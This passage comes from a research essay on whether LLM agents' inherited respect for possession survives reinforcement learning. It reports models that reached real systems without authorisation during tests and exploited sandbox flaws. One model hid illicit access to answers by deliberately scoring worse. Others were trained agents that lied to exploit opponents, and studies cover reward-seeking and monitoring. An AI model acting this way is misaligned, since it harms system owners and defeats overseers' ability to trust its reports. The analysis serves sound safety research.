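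Changing the payoffs would help with both problems. If the prize rose to 8 points while an injury still cost 6, fighting would score more than yielding whatever the other agent did. Against a fighter, fighting would earn an average of 1 point and yielding would earn 0. Against a yielder, fighting would earn 8 and yielding would earn 4. Fighting would then be the best choice in either role, by both the textbook analysis and a simple calculation, so neither could explain why holders still fought and intruders still yielded from the first round, if they did.

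The version with a defenceless holder would be a further check, because an intruder would have no injury to fear. Offering the same agents an unclaimed prize, as in the test proposed for the Sugarscape grid, would show whether they were simply passive.

Running the same model with and without reasoning before it answers would also help. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment on contributions to a shared fund in which reasoning models cooperated far less than some conventional ones. If Bourgeois play appeared only after a model had worked through the payoffs, calculation would be the better explanation. If it appeared in immediate answers and weakened with reasoning, the model would more likely have a habit that calculation could override. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked for the answer before the reason so that the stated reasoning wouldn't influence the choice.

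The researchers would run the base and post-trained versions of each model to locate the source of an inherited norm. A base model may not follow instructions, so they could present the contest as an unfinished record of play and measure the probability of each possible next move. They would have to give the post-trained model the same record, or a difference in format could look like an effect of training. If only the post-trained version favoured holders from the first contest onward, post-training would have either created the rule or made the model act on one it had already learned.

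## Do inherited norms survive training for reward?

A model that respects holders in its first contest may later stop, because developers often keep training their agents to finish tasks. This training usually scores only the result, such as whether the code runs, and not whose processor the agent used to run it. If taking what another agent holds leads to better scores, the training reinforces taking.

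No one seems to have measured respect for possession in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. But the mathematics of reward gives fairly definite predictions, and experiments on cooperation, promises and flattery provide evidence about parts of them.

### How much reward it takes to change a habit

A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its actions. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the policy the model started with, so that it does not forget how to write or reason while it chases reward. If π₀(a) is the starting probability of action a, π(a) its new probability and r(a) its reward, the training maximises

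Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that strikes the best balance is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose an agent takes a neighbour's unguarded credits 5 per cent of the time, and taking them earns 1 point more than leaving them. Its odds of taking them start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. When β is 1, training multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72, and the agent ends up taking them 12.5 per cent of the time. When β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, and the agent takes them 89 per cent of the time. The table adds two agents with stronger starting norms.

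| Takes at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 28% | 89% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

An inherited norm affects this calculation only through the starting probability. A strong norm is harder to override than a weak one, but if the penalty is small enough, any agent that sometimes takes at first will end up taking nearly always. If taking earns nothing extra, the penalty keeps the norm unchanged.

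The formula describes where training would end after unlimited trial and error. In real training, the model learns only from what it tries. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. With eight attempts per group, an agent that steals in 5 per cent of its attempts will do so at least once in about a third of groups. An agent that steals in 0.1 per cent of its attempts will do so in fewer than one group in a hundred, so training seldom has a successful theft to reinforce.

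*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this effect in models that could use a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the text the models had learned from, the models learned to switch where switching was rewarded in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half. The key kept earning rewards, and the models almost never tried the hammer. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting state affects the results of reinforcement learning, calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

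A norm against taking could survive in the same way, because an agent that nearly always finishes its work honestly gets rewarded for honest work. But the norm would be fragile. A long training run includes many attempts, and one environment that tempts the agent often enough may be enough to undo it. In the key-and-hammer experiment, once training had reinforced switching, the habit carried over to rules under which the model had never tried the specific action.

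### When the holder fights back

Taking unguarded credits meets no resistance, but in the Hawk-Dove game an intruder's payoff from fighting depends on how often holders fight back. If the holder fights with probability q, fighting earns the intruder (V − qC)/2 more on average than yielding, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from injury. Fighting is therefore the better choice only when q is below V/C, which is two-thirds for the usual values of V = 4 and C = 6.

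Suppose agents bring an imperfect version of the Bourgeois rule from pretraining. They fight 80 per cent of the time as holders and 30 per cent of the time as intruders. The table shows what each choice would earn them on average for three sizes of prize, with the injury fixed at 6.

| Prize | Intruder fights | Intruder yields | Holder fights | Holder yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
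| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.35 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

With a prize of 4, intruders do better by yielding and holders by fighting, so training for reward strengthens the norm and pushes both towards the full Bourgeois rule. With a prize of 5, intruders do better by yielding only if holders fight more than five-sixths of the time. Holders fight 80 per cent of the time, so intruders gain by fighting. With a prize of 8, fighting is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the norm cannot last.

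At 5, the outcome depends on whether the holders are also learning. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), some standard learning rules, taken in very small steps, follow the *replicator equation*, which biologists use for evolving populations. Under this equation, actions that earn more than the average become more common, and they spread faster when their advantage is larger. Holders gain 1.6 points by fighting and intruders only 0.1, so the holders change much faster. The holders' rate of fighting passes five-sixths before the intruders' rate has risen by one percentage point. After that, intruders lose by fighting, and the norm recovers.

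If a developer trains only the intruders and keeps the holders' weights fixed, the holders go on fighting 80 per cent of the time and the intruders learn to always fight. If the holders then start learning, they lose half a point on average when they fight and nothing when they yield, so they learn to yield and the agents end up with the reverse rule.

So payoffs determine whether the norm can survive, and when the prize is only slightly smaller than the injury, the order of training can determine whether it does. The second case is realistic. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that developers currently train agents one at a time and treat other agents as part of a fixed environment.

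### Three games that reward greed

Piche and colleagues tested what happens when language models learn together. They trained open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The prompt labeled the choices A and B and did not name the game. In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players could see the values. In the third, called Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each player privately received a rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin was worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players each sent one message,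 then stated how many coins they wanted.

A *split rule* determined each player's share from the two demands. With q items available, a player who asked for p₁ while the other asked for p₂ received q × p₁ / max(q, p₁ + p₂). If both players asked for all ten coins, each got 5. If one asked for ten and the other for five, they got about 6.7 and 3.3. Asking for more never reduced a player's share in that round.

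The pair earned the most when the player with the losing hand asked for nothing and the other earned 100 points, an average of 50. If both asked for everything, one earned 50 and the other 5, an average of 27.5.

When ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded each agent for its own score, every model ended at the greedy payoff in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for all the coins. In the game with hats and books, they learned to demand the most of everything, including items they valued less than the other player did.

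Piche and colleagues describe this as a loss of cooperative habits that the models had before training. Their evidence for these habits is weaker than their evidence for the greedy play that followed. All the models began the Prisoner's Dilemma above the greedy payoff of 1 point a round, but a model choosing A or B at random against a copy of itself would also do so, averaging 2.25. In the two splitting games, the Llama and Gemma models scored poorly from the beginning and moved directly to greedy play. Partway through training, the Qwen models cooperated better than greedy players for a while, then stopped.

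The penalty for leaving the starting policy could hardly have protected any habit. It was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other games, its coefficient β was 0.001, and the points were divided by 100 before it was applied. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an action that earned one extra point would then become about 22,000 times as likely relative to its alternative.

More important for possession, neither player held any coins or hats when a round began. An agent that asked for all ten coins took nothing the other player already had, so the experiment tested cooperation rather than respect for possession. The split rule also gave two players who both demanded everything the same shares as two who both asked for half. In Hawk-Dove terms, fights caused no injury, and a game without injury rewards fighting under any norm. Agents that respected possession could learn to make greedy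 demands in these games and still avoid challenging a holder who fights back.

The experiment provides more evidence about holders who do not resist. An agent in training can learn to exploit an accommodating opponent that never learns from its losses. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

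### Teaching agents to retaliate

The same researchers also tested a remedy called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better the game went after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the other player's advantage multiplied by the sum of the agent's own recent advantages. This term reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way learn something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating until the other player defects and resuming once the other player cooperates again.

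In Trust-and-Split, Qwen agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points against each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents. Against greedy agents, they lost narrowly, 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent to beat it, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more points.

They also tried rewarding each agent for the pair's total score. These agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other, scoring 49.9 points each, but they didn't retaliate against greedy agents, which beat them by 50.6 to 17.5.

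Advantage Alignment has its own weaknesses. Its agents somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also requires the other agent's rewards during training, which a company would rarely know for a competitor's agent.

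Retaliation can also emerge without a special method. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which pricing programs learned by reinforcement to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The programs had learned nothing from human writing, and the prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Training for reward therefore need not produce greed where agents can punish each other for it, though in this case customers paid higher prices because the programs did not undercut each other.

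### Selection and reasoning

Developers can also optimise agents without changing a model's weights, by keeping the agents that do well and discarding the rest. In the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes (2025), which Anagnou and Salge summarise, twelve agents running on the same model decided over twelve rounds how much to give each other. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

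Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. When agents could spend units to punish each other, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The rules were the same for all three models, so the payoffs alone did not determine the outcome. The models' existing tendencies affected which strategies they wrote and how they interpreted the advice. But runs of the same model also differed, and the prompt told agents to finish with as many units as possible. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents chose how much of their own to give and could not take from others.

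One comparison suggests that training for reward erodes inherited norms. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement to work through problems before answering. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a *public goods game*. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 of a token for each token it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

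Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. In 69 per cent of cases it gave a quarter of its tokens or less, which the conventional models never did.

The experiment doesn't show that training for reward removed a norm from o1-mini, because it compares models that differ in much besides reinforcement learning. More reasoning also doesn't always mean less giving. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, although the highest setting also had many free-riders. A free-rider keeps its own tokens, so an agent could contribute nothing to the fund and still fully respect what the others hold.

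### Habits that spread with success

Training can change a habit that the grader never looks at. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this *trait hitchhiking* and describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows some trait, and ω the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of a given response is fixed, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

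ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if training raises the probability of responses that show it. Suppose an agent uses another agent's processor time in 5 per cent of its attempts, and those attempts finish more tasks, so a training step makes them 20 per cent more likely. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, and the rate of taking rises from 5 to 6 per cent, even though the grader rewarded only finished tasks. If disputes over the processor made those attempts fail more often, the covariance would be negative and the rate would fall.

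Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the training rewarded correct answers whether or not they agreed with the hint. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across training conditions. The researchers measured how far wrong hints swayed the model's answers, a form of flattery, and the equation closely tracked how this changed over 100 training steps. In a simpler simulation, a trait unrelated to the reward rose or fell depending on whether it tended to accompany good or bad answers. A trait that never appeared could not spread, which agrees with the key-and-hammer result.

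The equation describes change but can't predict it far ahead, because it requires measuring the covariance again at each step. A developer who logged only completed tasks would miss a rise in taking. Also logging whose resources each attempt used would let the developer calculate the covariance before the habit became common.

### Restraint for the grader's sake

An agent can also keep behaving the same way but for a different reason. Some models learn to aim for whatever they think the grader will reward, a tendency called *reward-seeking*. Such an agent would leave someone else's files alone as long as it believed the grader disapproved of touching them.

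Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

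| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed dishonesty would be. The gap between its honesty rates under the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Averaging the two rates would hide most of the change. On questions of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers, while their choices between two parties who were not graders changed comparatively little.

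Promise-keeping is closer to respect for possession than sharing coins is, because both are widespread human norms that can interfere with a task. But the finding may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in ways that outsiders cannot fully compare, so we don't yet know why the results differed.

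The variety of the training may affect whether inherited norms survive. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, concludes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominate even when the starting model rarely reasons that way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework likewise predicts that, for a given amount of computing, varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Attention to the grader can help almost everywhere, while taking another agent's goods helps only where there are goods to take. By this reasoning, varied training is more likely to make an agent's restraint conditional than to make the agent steal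 habitually.

Good behaviour can mislead a developer if the model behaves well only to satisfy a grader. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to cheat on a software test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. A researcher could use Højmark's method to test whether an agent respects possession for the same reason. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that its grader deducts points for using other agents' files, and the other copy would learn that its grader scores only the finished work. If both left the files alone, their restraint would not depend on what they believed about the grader.

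### Incidents in real systems

Some trained models have used systems without permission. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during pre-release security tests. The tests called for attacks on simulated targets. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

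The models' false belief that their targets were imaginary, and so had no owner to respect, does not seem to fully explain the attacks. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models stayed within the exercise they had been given, never hid what they did and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack.

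Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company also looked for similar behaviour by running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, in cybersecurity and other areas. Models had exploited various mistakes in the set-up of their sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from outside systems. They did not compromise any system outside the sandbox in these cases.

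Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model evidently knew that it should not have had the answers, and so disguised what it had done.

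The attacks and the case of the answers involve other people's systems and access, so they are closer to possession than a public goods game is. In both, the agent used something it had no right to use, because doing so helped with its task. Training on task completion would be expected to encourage this. But Anthropic did not compare the models with versions from before reinforcement learning. A model trained only on text might have done the same under the same instructions, or might have lacked the skill to try. Both cases also concern permission, and none of the reports describes an agent deciding whether to displace another agent that was already using something.

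Anthropic responded partly with outside controls. One is a program that detects when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. This protects the owner without requiring any restraint from the model.

### Can later training restore restraint?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a developer can strengthen restraint by rewarding it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, with realistic scenarios in areas such as health, science and education. They trained traits including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered,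 and the gains persisted under prompts designed to undo them.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model gpt-oss-20B with 100 steps of training, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their invented scenarios were not good enough to teach those models much, or that the newer models had less room to improve. Neither group trained respect for possession directly, though fairness and awareness of risk overlap with it.

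Whether a penalty for theft outweighs the gain depends on how often the grader detects it. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which takes unguarded credits 5 per cent of the time, gains 1 point per theft and loses 2 whenever the grader detects one. If the grader detects half the thefts, taking earns nothing extra on average, and the rate stays at 5 per cent. If it detects 80 per cent, taking loses 0.6 points on average, and with β at 0.2 the rate falls to about 0.3 per cent. If it detects only 30 per cent, taking still gains 0.4 points on average, and the rate rises to 28 per cent despite the penalty.

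That calculation assumes the agent cannot tell which thefts the grader will notice. If it can, training may teach it to stop stealing only where detection is likely. Højmark and colleagues raise this worry about reward-seeking models in general. Further training might change what such a model believes the grader wants in particular settings without changing its aim of pleasing the grader. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Jagadeesh and colleagues found persistence under adversarial prompts, which is some evidence against this worry, but pressuring a model to misbehave is a different test from changing what it believes about its grader.

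New training can also displace the restored habit as easily as it displaced the original. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of worked examples from economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another to weigh its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The two then behaved differently in situations unlike the games, such as setting prices against a competitor. A small dataset could move the model in either direction, much as 2 per cent of contrary examples had overturned the trading-ship charter. Developers who restore restraint therefore need to test for it again after each later round of training. Anthropic, for example, reports substantial progress in reducing blackmail by models in test scenarios, but also new kinds of misbehaviour,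 such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

Restraint restored by retraining would serve another agent's owner as well as inherited restraint does. It would be weaker evidence of where the restraint came from, since a developer could presumably train the reverse rule with the same method. Researchers might still learn something from how much training each rule takes. They could start with a model that had learned to grab whatever it could reach, retrain one copy to respect holders and another to respect newcomers, and count the examples each copy needed. If the first copy needed far fewer, and a small network trained from scratch showed no such difference, then part of the human norm probably survived the training that suppressed it.
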